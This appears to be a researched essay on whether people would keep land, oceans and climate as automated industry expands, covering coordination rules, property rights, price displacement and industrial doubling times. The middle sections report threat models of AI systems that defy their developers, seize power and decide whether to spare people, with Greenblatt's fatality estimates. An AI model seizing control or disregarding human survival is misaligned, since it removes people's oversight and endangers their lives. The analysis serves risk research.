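Common rules could keep competition from displacing people, because they bind careless actors too. If everyone must divert the same 1% of their resources, nobody loses ground by doing it. Bostrom prefers taxes and subsidies to outright bans because they leave room for the activities that bring the greatest returns. But he doubts that one country could use them alone, since a country that sacrificed output for its values would lose to countries that did not. He concludes that only a "singleton", a single highest decision-making power, could keep selection in check. This could be a world government, a stable alliance, or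 a widely shared moral code that includes its own enforcement.

Such rules work only if participants can detect cheating and no outsider is strong enough to ignore them. An actor that valued growth for its own sake would have no reason to join voluntarily, so the others would need the power to restrain it. Assadi's other two conditions are a world government and strong coordination among many powers. To be confident that competition will not decide the future, one has to be confident that at least one of the three conditions will hold. If each had an even chance of holding given that the others had failed, there would still be a one in eight chance that none did.

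Assadi also notes that competition is far from all-powerful today. For instance, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though this probably makes them less competitive. One possible reason is that technology has been changing too fast for selection to produce the most competitive institutions. Another is that people now have far more than they need to survive, so they can keep practices that put them at a disadvantage. Both conditions could change if technological progress slowed and populations grew to the limit of their resources.

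The rules would also have to cover people. Alexander hoped that very capable automated companies might establish a rule of law among themselves to protect economic growth, and that it might include not killing everyone. In the fastest version of Critch's story, the three largest networks of factories agree to divide the Earth and the space above it into three sectors to avoid a conflict. People have no part in the agreement and still lose their farmland and water.

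## The view that sparing people costs too little to refuse

Paul Christiano agrees with Soares that an AI growing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and incidentally kill many people. In a reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guesses that the AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually reach by doing so. Keeping Earth livable would slow its expansion, probably by about a month. If so little is at stake for the AI, even a slight preference for human survival would outweigh its interest in more resources.

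People already make sacrifices of this size for things they barely care about. The world economy produces roughly $100 trillion a year, so a trillionth of it is about $100. Christiano thinks humanity would pay more than that to treat fictional characters well, or to respect gods that most people are fairly sure do not exist. But people have still cleared a great deal of wildlife habitat, because the farmland was worth far more to them than a trillionth of their income. The argument therefore depends on whether an AI would give up as little by sparing people as Christiano thinks.

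Christiano also considers it more important and more plausible that rapid industrial growth would ruin Earth's climate than that it would block the Sun. The likely order of events supports this, because an industry that began on Earth could ruin the climate long before a Dyson swarm darkened the sky. Leaving a gap in a finished Dyson swarm would sacrifice less than a billionth of the Sun's light, whereas protecting the climate would mean holding industry back early, when it was growing fastest.

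### What a month's delay would cost

For a patient AI that wants as much of the universe as it can get, a month's delay matters mainly because the expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of its probes' range. A probe moving at nearly the speed of light could still reach a region with a radius of about 16.5 billion light-years at today's scale, and that radius shrinks by about one light-year a year. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so a year's delay loses about 3/(16.5×10⁹) of the region, or one part in 5.5 billion. A month's delay loses about one part in 66 billion, well inside Christiano's range.

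Delay would lose more resources if other civilizations were also expanding and kept whatever they reached first. But if they were typically a billion light-years apart and traveled at close to the speed of light, a month's delay would still lose only about one part in 4 billion of the available resources.

In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, David Denkenberger, who ran a small survey on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2025, also estimates a delay of about a month. Denkenberger puts the loss at around one part in a trillion, which is closer to what a two-day delay would lose, but the argument works with either figure. The builders of a Dyson swarm would also have to let sunlight through to Earth and direct the swarm's infrared radiation away from it, a lasting loss that Denkenberger considers negligible next to the energy and matter of other galaxies.

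The length of the delay is much less certain than the loss from each month of it. Christiano says the delay depends on how the growth unfolds and would be hours or days if AI progress were as abrupt as researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect. People left alive might also try to build a rival AI, so the AI might have reason to guard them. Carl Shulman replied to Soares that even several superintelligent guards per person would use little energy compared with what the person's body needs.

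### From a livable Earth to stored minds

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping people physically alive would delay industrial expansion by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. The length of the delay depends on how much the AI preserves.

| What the AI preserves | Share of its eventual resources | What people lose |
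|---|---|---|
| Earth, without catastrophic environmental damage | Probably less than a billionth | Perhaps some land and resources |
| People, in shelters | Less than preserving Earth | The oceans, the climate and the living world |
| People's minds, scanned and run as software | Perhaps a trillionth or less | Their bodies as well |

Moving people into shelters would require the AI to give up less than keeping the planet livable, because it could still use Earth for industry. It could build at full speed until it had enough factories to make the shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then let the oceans boil. Storing people's minds would require even less, since the AI would only have to scan people before it destroyed their surroundings.

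### How Greenblatt reaches 25% and 15%

Greenblatt estimates that if an AI takeover happened, industrial expansion would have about a 25% chance of killing a large fraction of people, including about a 15% chance of killing everyone. In such a takeover, AI systems that defy their developers' intentions seize effectively all power.

Greenblatt starts with an 85% chance that the AI systems have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. He gives a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, so the chance that people are protected is 0.85 × 0.80, or about 70%. He also gives perhaps a 30% chance that the motive is much stronger, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources. A motive that strong would overcome most of the obstacles, so he lowers the 20% to 15%, which raises the chance of protection to about 72%. The possibility that the AI systems do not want rapid industrial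 growth at all raises it to roughly 75%, leaving a 25% chance that a large fraction of people die.

Greenblatt does not derive the 15% chance of extinction in the same way. That figure leaves a 10% chance that industry kills a large fraction of people but not everyone. Greenblatt's expected death toll from industrial expansion is about 30% of people. Extinction contributes 15 percentage points, other cases of mass death about 7, and cases with fewer deaths about 7 more. On average, then, around 70% of people die in the cases of mass death short of extinction, and around 9% in the cases with fewer deaths. Including deliberate killing and deaths during the takeover raises the expected death toll to about 50% of people and the chance of extinction to 25%.

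All of these figures are personal guesses. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. In a comment under Soares's post, Greenblatt first gave a 50% chance that AI systems would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover, and later lowered it to about 20%, though no experiment prompted the change.

The result depends most on the 85% chance that an AI would care slightly about people. A reader of the Redwood Research notes found the reasoning sound but could not put that chance above 10% to 15%. With that range and Greenblatt's other numbers, the chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people rises from 25% to nearly 90%. Christiano could accept a 50% chance that an AI would care a little, but not one as low as 10%. At 50%, mass death would be somewhat more likely than not.

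### When slight concern would not be enough

Greenblatt makes an exception for impatient AI systems. If an AI valued everything 1% less for each year it had to wait, delaying all its plans by a month would reduce their value by about 0.08%, a loss about 55 million times as large as that from the lost galaxies. Even a discount of 0.0012% a year would raise the loss from a month's delay to one part in a million. The very low estimates of what an AI would lose by sparing people therefore hold only if it has almost unlimited patience. An AI with a 1% discount rate might still spare people, but it would need the stronger kind of concern, enough to give up about a thousandth of its resources. Greenblatt thinks that impatient AI systems would be less interested in taking over and more willing to make deals with people.

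An industrial race could also make the delay too great a sacrifice, since an AI that paused could fall far behind its rivals. Greenblatt's exception applies if the competing AI systems cannot coordinate and if protecting people would take a substantial share of any one system's resources. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover, ahead of complete indifference.

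Finally, an AI might have a motive to spare people but never act on it. A builder willing to pay a cent to save an ant colony would not search the site for ants, because the search would cost more than a cent. Greenblatt observes that people and organizations are bad at pursuing tiny priorities that take few resources and have little to do with their other work. An AI running a vast industrial program might be better at this, so Greenblatt considers this failure plausible but unlikely.

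An AI that cares slightly about people would not necessarily give up a correspondingly small share of what it has to spare them, though the estimates also assume it would. A month's delay would mean losing about 30% of one galaxy on average, which is tens of billions of stars. The AI could prefer a universe with people to an otherwise identical one without them and still prefer the stars to the people. Similarly, a collector may think a cheap print is better than a bare wall but never hang it, because a better picture is always available for the space.

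Greenblatt's 85% must therefore be the chance that an AI would give up a billionth of its resources to spare people, however much it could otherwise do with that billionth. People sometimes show this kind of concern. Few would destroy an inhabited planet to gain an extra galaxy, even if they could put the galaxy to good use, because they think it matters that somebody already lives on the planet. An AI that judged only the final arrangement of matter would see no difference between people who already exist and other things it could make from the same material.

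### Would an AI care even slightly?

Slight concern for people could come from the AI's own preferences, which training on human culture may have shaped, or from others who would reward it for sparing people. These others might be aliens it meets later or civilizations it can never contact. In the second case, the AI respects the civilizations' wishes because it expects them to respect its own in return, an idea known as acausal trade. Soares has called one version of this reasoning "mumbojumbo".

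Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit about people is almost as hard as the entire alignment problem, because the concern would have to last as the AI became far more capable and reconsidered its goals. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI with a million or more preferences, one of which is that free people get what they want. They argue that the AI's other preferences would distort this one, so people might not get a millionth of the universe to use as they liked, and the share set aside for them might go to something they would not recognize as help. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they grant that an AI might keep people alive but consider extinction far more likely.

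The reader who doubted the 85% adds that a takeover would be evidence about whether the AI cares about people. If developers had made an AI care about people in the right way, it probably would not have seized power from them. This is a good reason to expect an AI that has taken over to care less about people than AI systems in general do. It does not reduce the chance that the AI cares to almost nothing, because an AI could oppose its developers over one goal and still have others that favor people.

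Christiano answers that preferences form messily, and that there are many ways an AI could come to care a little about the civilization that created it. He knows of no intelligent system that could be relied on not to care at all. But the only intelligent systems anyone has observed are humans, other animals and AI models trained on human writing. That is too little evidence to predict confidently either that a superintelligence would be completely indifferent or that it would be willing to give up resources to spare people.

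If an AI would lose almost nothing by sparing Earth, it would also lose almost nothing by turning Earth into something it slightly preferred, so preferences that are bad for people gain influence too. Christiano mentions an AI that wants to make this planet in particular into a giant data center. Such an AI might have no wish to harm anyone and no need for the extra computing power, but people would still lose their habitat.

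### Survival without a habitat

Greenblatt's probabilities concern death, and people can lose their habitat without dying. The Redwood Research notes say that an AI with a very small motive to spare people might still boil the oceans and destroy the living world while keeping people in a shelter. They also count people as alive if the AI has replaced their bodies with software copies of their minds, provided they agreed or would agree on reflection. Greenblatt's numbers therefore imply a chance higher than 25% that industrial expansion would displace most people after a takeover, though the notes do not say how much higher.

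Two scenarios in Denkenberger's survey illustrate how little humanity might keep even if it avoids extinction. In one, an AI freezes people before its expansion overheats Earth and revives them once the planet has recovered. In the other, about a thousand people live in a space station forever. Denkenberger asked which outcomes people would call doom and did not claim that these were likely.

An AI that wanted people to survive but was indifferent to Earth would tend to house them in shelters. It would use as few resources as possible to keep them alive, for the same reason that a completely indifferent AI would not keep them alive at all. Preserving livable land, oceans and a stable climate would take more resources than building shelters, and the AI would gain nothing it valued. An AI that cared about what people wanted would have a reason to use the extra resources, because most people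 would rather keep Earth than live in a shelter. Even then, the total would probably be less than a billionth of its resources.

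## The view that ownership and institutions decide the outcome

Greenblatt's estimates apply after AI systems have seized power. If they never do, people may still own land, elect governments and collect taxes while machines do most of the work. On the institutional view, whether people then keep their habitat depends on who owns the resources, who receives the income and what the law can enforce. Some proponents expect property and elections to make people rich enough to protect whatever they value. Others think an economy organized around growth would itself destroy the habitat.

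### A society rich enough to leave the oceans alone

Carl Shulman makes the optimistic case in the 80,000 Hours interview. He expects an automated economy to grow very quickly until natural resources, rather than labor, limit it. By then, people would be rich enough to leave some of those resources unused. Most of the open ocean has little life because nutrients sink below the sunlit surface, and industry could cover it with floating solar platforms. But if people preferred to keep the oceans empty, Shulman says, they could move energy-intensive industry into space. Computing would be the easiest to move because its product is information, which can travel back to Earth by radio.

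Governments would spread the wealth. Some already spend half of national output, so if output rose a hundredfold and their spending patterns stayed the same, people without wages would be far richer than they are now. Redistribution would also do less economic damage. High taxes on work and investment discourage both, but auctioning the use of land or sunlight does not reduce the supply of either. Land per person varies between countries, from Singapore with about 8,000 people per square kilometer to Australia and Canada with two or three. Shulman suggests that countries could receive quotas for the heat their industry releases, perhaps in proportion to population, which would partly offset these differences.

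Rich people would still have to choose protection over other things they could buy. Phil Trammell, an economist at Stanford, says in an interview with the research group Epoch AI that societies have usually given up more consumption for safety as they grew richer, for example by spending a larger share of their income on medicine. But he warns that new products could reverse this pattern if they were so enjoyable that people accepted more danger to get them. People would also have to choose an empty ocean over those products.

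Shulman's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objects that people already block new houses and power plants, so they would hardly allow a thousandfold increase in construction. Shulman replies that some places would. Even if the United States refused, the United Arab Emirates would probably agree if that could multiply its income a hundredfold. Restrictions on nuclear power held because no single permissive country could capture most of the benefit. France, for example, could not supply the whole world with cheap electricity. A robot economy, however, could start in one permissive country and spread to its trading partners, the oceans and space. Shulman thinks an agreement among the great powers could slow this down significantly, but doubts that national rules alone could.

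That reply undermines the example of the empty oceans. Most of the ocean lies outside any country's territory, so no electorate can decide on its own to leave it empty. Shulman warns that a country with a year's lead could claim unowned resources before others caught up, and recommends signing treaties to prevent this while the leading countries still need others' cooperation. The optimistic case also depends on democracy. A dictator who no longer needed citizens as soldiers or taxpayers could keep the income from natural resources, and emigrating might be people's best protection.

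### Why AI systems might respect human property

In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), Robin Hanson compares living among superior machines to retiring abroad. Retirees have little labor to sell, so they look for a country where people will not rob them, even if those people have different values. Hanson argues that people could live comfortably on their savings, even in a very strange world, if machines settled disputes among themselves under the same law that protected people.

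Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* explains why machines might keep to that law even after human labor became worthless. Alaska has about $1 trillion of property that the federal government doesn't own. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could easily defeat them in a war. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't seize it is that every other owner would then fear for their own property, and investment would collapse. AI systems that owned property would have the same reason not to rob people, so Assadi proposes giving them wages and property.

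Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a similar proposal in the *Virginia Law Review*, which is to give AI systems the right to make contracts and hold property, as companies can. They argue that current law traps people and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other first. Assadi notes that their argument assumes AI systems will want to buy human labor, while the Alaska argument does not.

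In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, Katja Grace considers the simplest argument that a powerful AI would steal. On this argument, the AI would take a person's property if it could gain more than it lost by doing so, after allowing for anything the person might have produced. Grace doubts that this reasoning about one AI and one person applies in a world with many AIs and many people, where a thief must also consider what everyone else will do.

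An ice cream seller on a beach is safe from Amazon, a far better organized company, because the same courts protect both. British colonists in Tasmania shared no legal system with the people they found there, and took everything from them. A shared legal system would stop protecting people if one AI could defeat everyone else, because that AI would not need it. The protection would also fail if AI systems cooperated so well that they could do without property rights, or if they could agree to protect only property owned by AIs. Assadi thinks people would be safest if many kinds of AI joined the human economy gradually.

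Even perfect respect for property would rule out only theft. It would not stop a factory from warming the atmosphere or a buyer from offering more for land than a farmer can. Assadi's proposal would even give AI systems their own money to bid with. Hanson acknowledges a mild form of this problem in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, writing that someone who likes sea views should hope that rich neighbors prefer mountains. Hanson thinks modest savings and secure property could still keep people's descendants alive. But machines and people both need land and energy, so they cannot avoid competing as easily as neighbors who prefer different views.

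### Displacement by price

If using a hectare or a kilowatt-hour for machines earns more than people can pay for it, the owner will sell it for machine use, and people who own no land or other capital will go without. This can happen without anyone breaking a law or wishing harm. Economist Noah Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2026) gives two precedents. Agribusiness uses most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. In India in the late 1800s, farmers grew cash crops for distant buyers, which historians think worsened a famine that killed millions.

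Smith is fairly optimistic about jobs because, as long as computing power is scarce, its owners will use it for the most valuable work and leave other work to people, even if AI could do that work better. However, people need energy to live, but they don't need computing power. If energy became the scarce input instead, AI's owners could bid its price up until others could not afford fuel or food. Smith expects most governments to prevent this and favors laws that keep data centers from taking too much land and energy.

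Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses a standard model of production to show how land can hold wages down. Output is

Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ·Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1,

where A is technology, L is labor, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and W is land. AI that can do every job adds to L, and investment adds to K, but nobody can add to W. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which is aY/L. By the same rule, a hectare earns cY/W.

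Suppose that labor and capital both grow a thousandfold and that land's exponent c is 0.1. Without better technology, wages fall by half (1000^(−0.1) ≈ 0.5), while the rent on a hectare rises about 500-fold. Better technology could reverse the fall in wages, and Barnett expects it might for many years, but it would raise rents by the same proportion. The amount of land that a wage can rent is (a/c)·(W/L), which does not depend on technology (A), so in this example it falls to a thousandth of its original level however fast technology improves. People could still eat if technology let farmers grow the same food on much less land.

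In the past, wages could not stay below what workers needed to survive, because workers died and the labor shortage pushed wages up again. AI removes this floor if it can work for less than the price of a person's food. Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. These guesses are only about wages, and Barnett notes that people could live well on dividends, welfare or charity.

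### One hectare of wheat or solar panels

If a hectare yields 3.5 tonnes of wheat a year, roughly the world average, and wheat sells for $200 a tonne, the farmer takes in $700 before paying for seed, fertilizer and fuel.

Solar panels on the same hectare would earn far more. *Land Requirements for Utility-Scale PV* (Bolinger and Bolinger, 2022) found that American solar plants whose panels turn to follow the sun produce about 970 megawatt-hours (MWh) per hectare each year. Nearly all new American projects use such panels, according to Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Utility-Scale Solar* (2025). At the North American contract price in PV Tech's *North American solar PPA prices climb to US$61.67/MWh* (2026), the hectare would earn about $60,000 a year.

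Most of that pays for the plant. The investment bank Lazard estimated that building and running a new US solar plant, including a return for investors, cost an average of $58 per MWh in 2025, according to PV Tech's *US utility-scale solar PV LCOE tightens to US$38-78/MWh in 2025* (2025). pv magazine's *U.S. solar LCOE on the rise, Lazard says* (2026) reports an 18% rise in 2026, which would bring the average to about $68. The cheapest new plants cost $40 per MWh, according to TaiyangNews' *Lazard* (2026).

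| Use of one hectare | Yearly income | Yearly cost | Left for the landowner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | $700 | Farming costs | Less than $700 |
| Solar, cheapest new plants in 2026 | $60,000 | $39,000 | $21,000 |
| Solar, average cost in 2025 | $60,000 | $56,000 | $4,000 |
| Solar, average cost after the 18% rise | $60,000 | $66,000 | −$6,000 |

The farmer's entire $700 comes to 72 cents per MWh when spread over 970 MWh, so wheat barely affects the choice. A solar developer who can sell power for even a dollar per MWh above cost can outbid the farmer, and nobody will build a plant that cannot cover its costs.

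Farmland survives mainly because demand for electricity is limited, especially at noon. Neighboring solar plants all produce at the same hours, so each new one lowers the price the others receive. In Europe the price often falls below zero. Grid operators also order plants to switch off when there is too much power. An analyst at the research company BNEF told PV Tech that these two problems are slowing the industry's growth. BNEF forecast that developers would build less solar in 2026 than in 2025, which would be the first annual decline. At American yields, panels could match the world's entire electricity production, about 31,000 terawatt-hours a year, on about 32 million hectares, equal to about 2% of the world's cropland. Developers also need permits and grid connections, and they can often use deserts or roofs instead of farmland.

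Now suppose demand for electricity has no ceiling, because AI systems can turn any amount of it into something they can sell. A new plant would no longer lower the price that other plants receive. Electricity production would need an area as large as all cropland before it had doubled six times from today's level. Builders might fill the deserts first, but eventually they would want farmland too. To match a solar plant that would leave the landowner $21,000, a farmer would need to sell wheat for at least $6,000 a tonne, 30 times the present price. An adult needs about 250 kg of wheat a year to get enough calories from it alone. The cost of that much wheat would rise from $50 to $1,500, more than the yearly income of someone who lives on $3 a day.

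The machines' operators might be able to pay much more for electricity. One MWh would run a computer as efficient as a human brain, at 20 watts, for 50,000 hours. At $100 an hour, a wage that Shulman uses for skilled work, that work would be worth $5 million. Its price would fall steeply once it became abundant, but electricity could still sell for $500 per MWh if the work kept a ten-thousandth of its present value. Machines that ran through the night would need batteries, and solar power with storage costs up to $156 per MWh in Lazard's 2026 estimates. Even at that cost, a hectare of solar panels would leave its owner about $330,000 a year. For wheat to earn as much from the same land, a year's supply for one person would have to cost about $24,000.

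### Who receives the income from the land

A person who owned the land that grew their food would not be outbid. It takes a fourteenth of a hectare to grow 250 kg of wheat. When that wheat costs $1,500, the plot also rents for $1,500, so its owner can farm it or lease it out and buy the wheat. The same is true if both rise to $24,000. Higher rents threaten people who must buy food and own nothing that rises in value with food prices, including most people who live in city apartments. Even landowners could lose their plots if property taxes rose with land values and they had no other income.

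A share of the income from the machines would protect people without land. If there were ten hectares of solar panels for every hectare of wheat, a 10% tax on the land rent from solar plants would raise enough to buy all the wheat at the higher price. If the ratio were a hundred to one, a 1% tax would be enough. Dividends from a public fund that owned AI companies could also protect people without land. Either protection would last only as long as people could enforce their claim on the income.

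Money would not protect everything people need. Someone with a large dividend can buy wheat even when data centers compete for farmland, but cannot buy a cooler climate alone. If each landowner leases to the highest bidder, their tenants' combined resource use can exceed what rivers and the atmosphere can sustain, even though every owner has been paid.

### An economy built for growth

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, regard the economic system as the source of the danger. They work in post-growth economics, which holds that rich countries should aim for well-being within environmental limits instead of GDP growth. Alignment usually means making an AI's goals match human values. O'Neill and colleagues argue that this can't succeed if companies build AI in an economy whose goal is endless growth, because the AI will learn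 to pursue growth too. A superintelligent AI might then treat people as one more resource. Even without such an AI, they expect explosive growth to be catastrophic for the environment, because they think efficiency gains would be too small to offset it.

They offer no experiment to show that an AI adopts the goal of the economy around it, and developers do not train models to raise GDP. But competition could have a similar effect even if growth is not the AI's goal. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, agents that never learned the payment rule still came to behave in the ways it rewarded, because the unprofitable ones went bankrupt.

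Their main remedy is satisficing, which means getting enough of several things instead of as much as possible of one. An AI would have to meet minimum levels of health, food, income and other needs while staying within environmental limits, and a surplus in one need could not make up for a shortfall in another. They base this on the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", in which the inner ring stands for human needs and the outer ring for what the planet can bear. Caps on data centers' energy use or on computing power would enforce the outer limit, and taxes on environmental damage would discourage uses of AI that were not worth the harm.

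O'Neill and colleagues would also govern AI as a global commons, with many overlapping public bodies responsible for data, energy and computing power. Leading AI companies could become nonprofits under collective ownership, or governments could replace them with an international laboratory modeled on CERN, the European particle physics center. O'Neill and colleagues would allocate resources by need, through free public services, rather than by ability to pay, as markets do. This would directly address displacement by price, because people would no longer lose land to machines by being outbid.

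Economists have long objected that planners cannot know enough to replace prices. O'Neill and colleagues answer that advanced AI might do the necessary calculations. This would address the computing problem, but prices also reflect what people are willing to give up, and property gives them a reason to invest. Assadi cites Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalized industry, seized crops and banned private trade. Output collapsed, and Lenin retreated from these policies within a few years. But a civil war was under way, and the post-growth proposals are far milder. Assadi also accepts that the Nordic countries and modern China combine large public sectors with property rights secure enough for investment.

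Mainstream economists more often reply that growth is the wrong target. GDP measures value, not material or land use, so a government can tax or cap the damage and let everything else grow. Smith's limits on data centers, Shulman's resource auctions, and the caps and taxes that O'Neill and colleagues propose all follow this approach. The remaining disagreement is largely political. Post-growth economists doubt that governments that depend on growth, and companies that profit from it, would keep a cap once it became expensive. Their critics reply that growth pays for welfare and makes people more willing to protect nature.

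Shulman's point about permissive countries creates a problem for both sides. A country that chose to have enough instead of more could look after its own territory for a time, and so could one that grew rich and chose to protect its coast. But unless an agreement also bound other countries, neither could stop them from building on the open ocean or heating the shared atmosphere.

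## How fast could industry that builds itself grow?

International agreements take a long time to negotiate. The talks that produced the present law of the sea ran from 1973 to 1982. Over nine years, an economy that grows by 3% a year, about the world's recent pace, becomes 30% larger, while industry that doubled every year would become about 500 times larger. Ten doublings of energy use would create enough waste heat to threaten people's habitat, so the doubling time largely determines how much time governments would have to negotiate limits.

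### Why labor limits growth today

A workshop with one machinist gains little from a second lathe, because nobody is free to run it. A whole economy is limited in the same way. Factories can make more machines, but raising and training another worker takes about twenty years. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving explains that people therefore consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

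AI would remove this limit if it could control robots as well as people control their bodies. Factories could then make workers along with the machines they operate. Binder considers a robot that costs $30,000 and replaces labor worth $30 an hour. Working around the clock, it would earn $720 a day and pay for itself in six weeks.

Binder expects that an AI able to do every remote job could do physical work too. For decades, people have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material and build structures underwater, which suggests that robots are limited more by their control than by their hardware. But nobody has yet shown that AI can control machines well enough across the full range of mining, construction and factory work.

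### Doubling time from output and capital

Suppose that machines and buildings worth K produce new machines and buildings worth Y each year, and that their owners add all of this output to the stock. The stock then grows at the rate g = Y/K, and it doubles every

ln 2 / g = 0.69 × K/Y years.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar apply this ratio to US manufacturing in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They put manufacturers' physical capital in 2022 at $5.4 trillion and their value added that year at $2.6 trillion. (The note prints billions by mistake. The Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry* (2025) gives value added of $2,684.5 billion.) Dividing capital by value added gives about two years, the time manufacturers would need to reproduce their capital. If they reinvested continuously, the new capital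 would start producing before the two years were up, so the doubling time would be 0.69 × 2, or about 1.4 years.

Forethought then adjusts the two-year figure, which leaves out the cost of replacing human labor. Automated factories could run day and night, which should more than make up for that cost. Better management by AI might also shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, bringing the estimate to a year or less. A separate calculation starts from a $100,000 humanoid robot that does the work of six average workers. The robot would earn back its price in five months, but its makers would also have to build new factories very quickly, which raises the estimate to about a year again. The note is not entirely consistent, since its appendix concludes with an estimate of "a few years".

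Manufacturing also buys metal, electricity and transport from other industries, whose mines, power plants and railways are not part of the $5.4 trillion. A self-building economy would have to expand those too.

### From two industries to 402

In a hypothetical economy with only machine factories and power plants, the factories need $100 of machines and $10 of electricity to make $100 of new machines a year. The power plants need $4 of machines for every dollar of electricity they supply each year, so supplying $10 takes another $40 of machines. Altogether, $140 of machines produces $100 of new machines a year. The growth rate is 100/140, or 0.71 a year, and the economy doubles in about 0.97 years. If a tenth of all machines wore out each year, $14 of the output would have to replace them, and doubling would take about 1.1 years.

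Binder does this calculation for 402 US industries. Government "input-output" tables record what each industry buys from every other, and companion tables record the equipment and buildings each one holds. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables in the 1930s, and the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow. Binder assumes that machines do all the work but that production methods are otherwise those used in the US in 2017.

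| Assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Owners reinvest all output | About 1 year |
| The same, with construction delays | Well under 2 years |
| Owners reinvest half of output | 20 months |
| Solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants replace fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years than to 1 |

Competition would favor fossil fuels at today's costs. If two countries started with equal industry, and one doubled it every year by burning fossil fuels while the other doubled it every two years without them, the second would have a quarter as much industry as the first after four years.

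The economy that grows fastest is also unusually damaging to land, because it concentrates on machinery, metals and construction instead of services. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so poorer ores would barely slow growth, but they would affect people who live near mines. Binder's first technical post, *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, estimates that in an economy ten times larger, miners would have to use ore with about 0.15% copper, down from an average of 0.5% today. Producing ten times as much copper could then require up to 33 times as much ore, unless manufacturers switched to aluminum.

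Computer chips are a weaker point in the argument. A reader of the post thinks chip production could slow the growth of everything else, because chip plants are complex and slow to build. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so producers could start building extra plants early. Binder admits, however, to not having studied the industry in detail. If robots cost ten times as much as Binder assumes and AI workers needed ten times as much computing power, doubling would take just over two years with factories running their present hours.

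### The slow first years

An economy cannot grow at its maximum rate until it has the right mix of industries. Suppose the two-industry economy starts with $400 of power plants, which mostly supply homes, and with factories that make only $20 of machines a year. Those factories would need 20 years to build a second set of power plants, so they would first have to build more factories.

*The AI industrial explosion part 2* models this transition for 71 US industries while keeping people's consumption at or above today's level. Machinery and metal production double within months because they start small. Electricity production grows much more slowly because the power industry is already large and needs a lot of equipment per dollar of output. If factories run around the clock, owners invest half of output, and new capital takes six months to come into use, electricity production doubles after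 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. If owners invest only 30% and the delay is a year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

These years count from full automation, not from today. Binder does not predict when full automation will happen, but mentions both 2030 and 2050 as possible dates for AI that can do all human intellectual work.

### Could growth keep speeding up?

Forethought describes three stages of an industrial explosion. In the first, AI directs human workers, for instance by watching through their phones and telling them what to do next. Better individual work, better-run companies and a larger manual workforce might together raise physical output about tenfold, but only once. In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. In the third, molecule-sized machines do the building, because small machines can copy themselves faster than large ones. Nobody has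 built general-purpose machines of that kind, so this stage is much more speculative.

Growth would accelerate during the second stage if robots became cheaper to make as companies gained experience. Forethought estimates that costs across the economy halve about every three doublings. Robots that cost half as much to make can multiply twice as fast, so if the first three doublings took a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that three months each. The total time (3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … years) would never exceed six years, however many doublings there were, so something would have to stop the acceleration within that time.

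Forethought uses animals to estimate the maximum growth rate. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so it suggests that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks. The comparison shows that complex things can copy themselves quickly, but flies and rats eat food that other organisms have already made. Machines would have to dig up and refine their own materials, and solar-powered ones would have to wait for their panels to collect enough energy to make more panels. But engineers might design something that multiplies faster than any animal, so the comparison does not set a strict limit.

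How much growth speeds up also depends on whether one counts only robots or industry as a whole. Companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots when Forethought wrote, and 5% of the sunlight that reaches Earth could power 10¹⁴ of them. The number of robots could therefore double 30 times, which would give industry enough experience to cut their doubling time from a year to a few hours. But the mines, power plants and factories that supply robots are already enormous, and humanity's energy use would reach 5% of that sunlight after only nine doublings. If costs halved every three doublings, industry as a whole would by then be growing eight times as fast, with a doubling time of about six weeks. If costs halved every five doublings, the doubling time would be about three and a half months. Forethought accepts that factories and infrastructure could slow the growth in robots in this way.

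Industry could grow somewhat faster even without new inventions. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* estimates a doubling time of four to eight months if an automated economy changes how it uses existing methods. Such an economy would not need offices or driver's cabs. It would build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, since a machine made to last 30 years is a poor investment when everything doubles every year. It would also bring back older methods that used more workers and less machinery, because robot workers would be cheap. Binder considers several of these gains uncertain.

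### How fast robot production is growing now

Factories today make few robots that could replace a manual worker. Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, is in early production, according to *Tesla and Amazon are building the workforce a 1921 play imagined* (Alexander, 2026). In *The Robotics Bottleneck*, Pethokoukis (2026) thinks humanoid robots may be in the very early days of commercial use. Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many robots of each type companies made in 2025 and how fast yearly production was growing.

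| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arm | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
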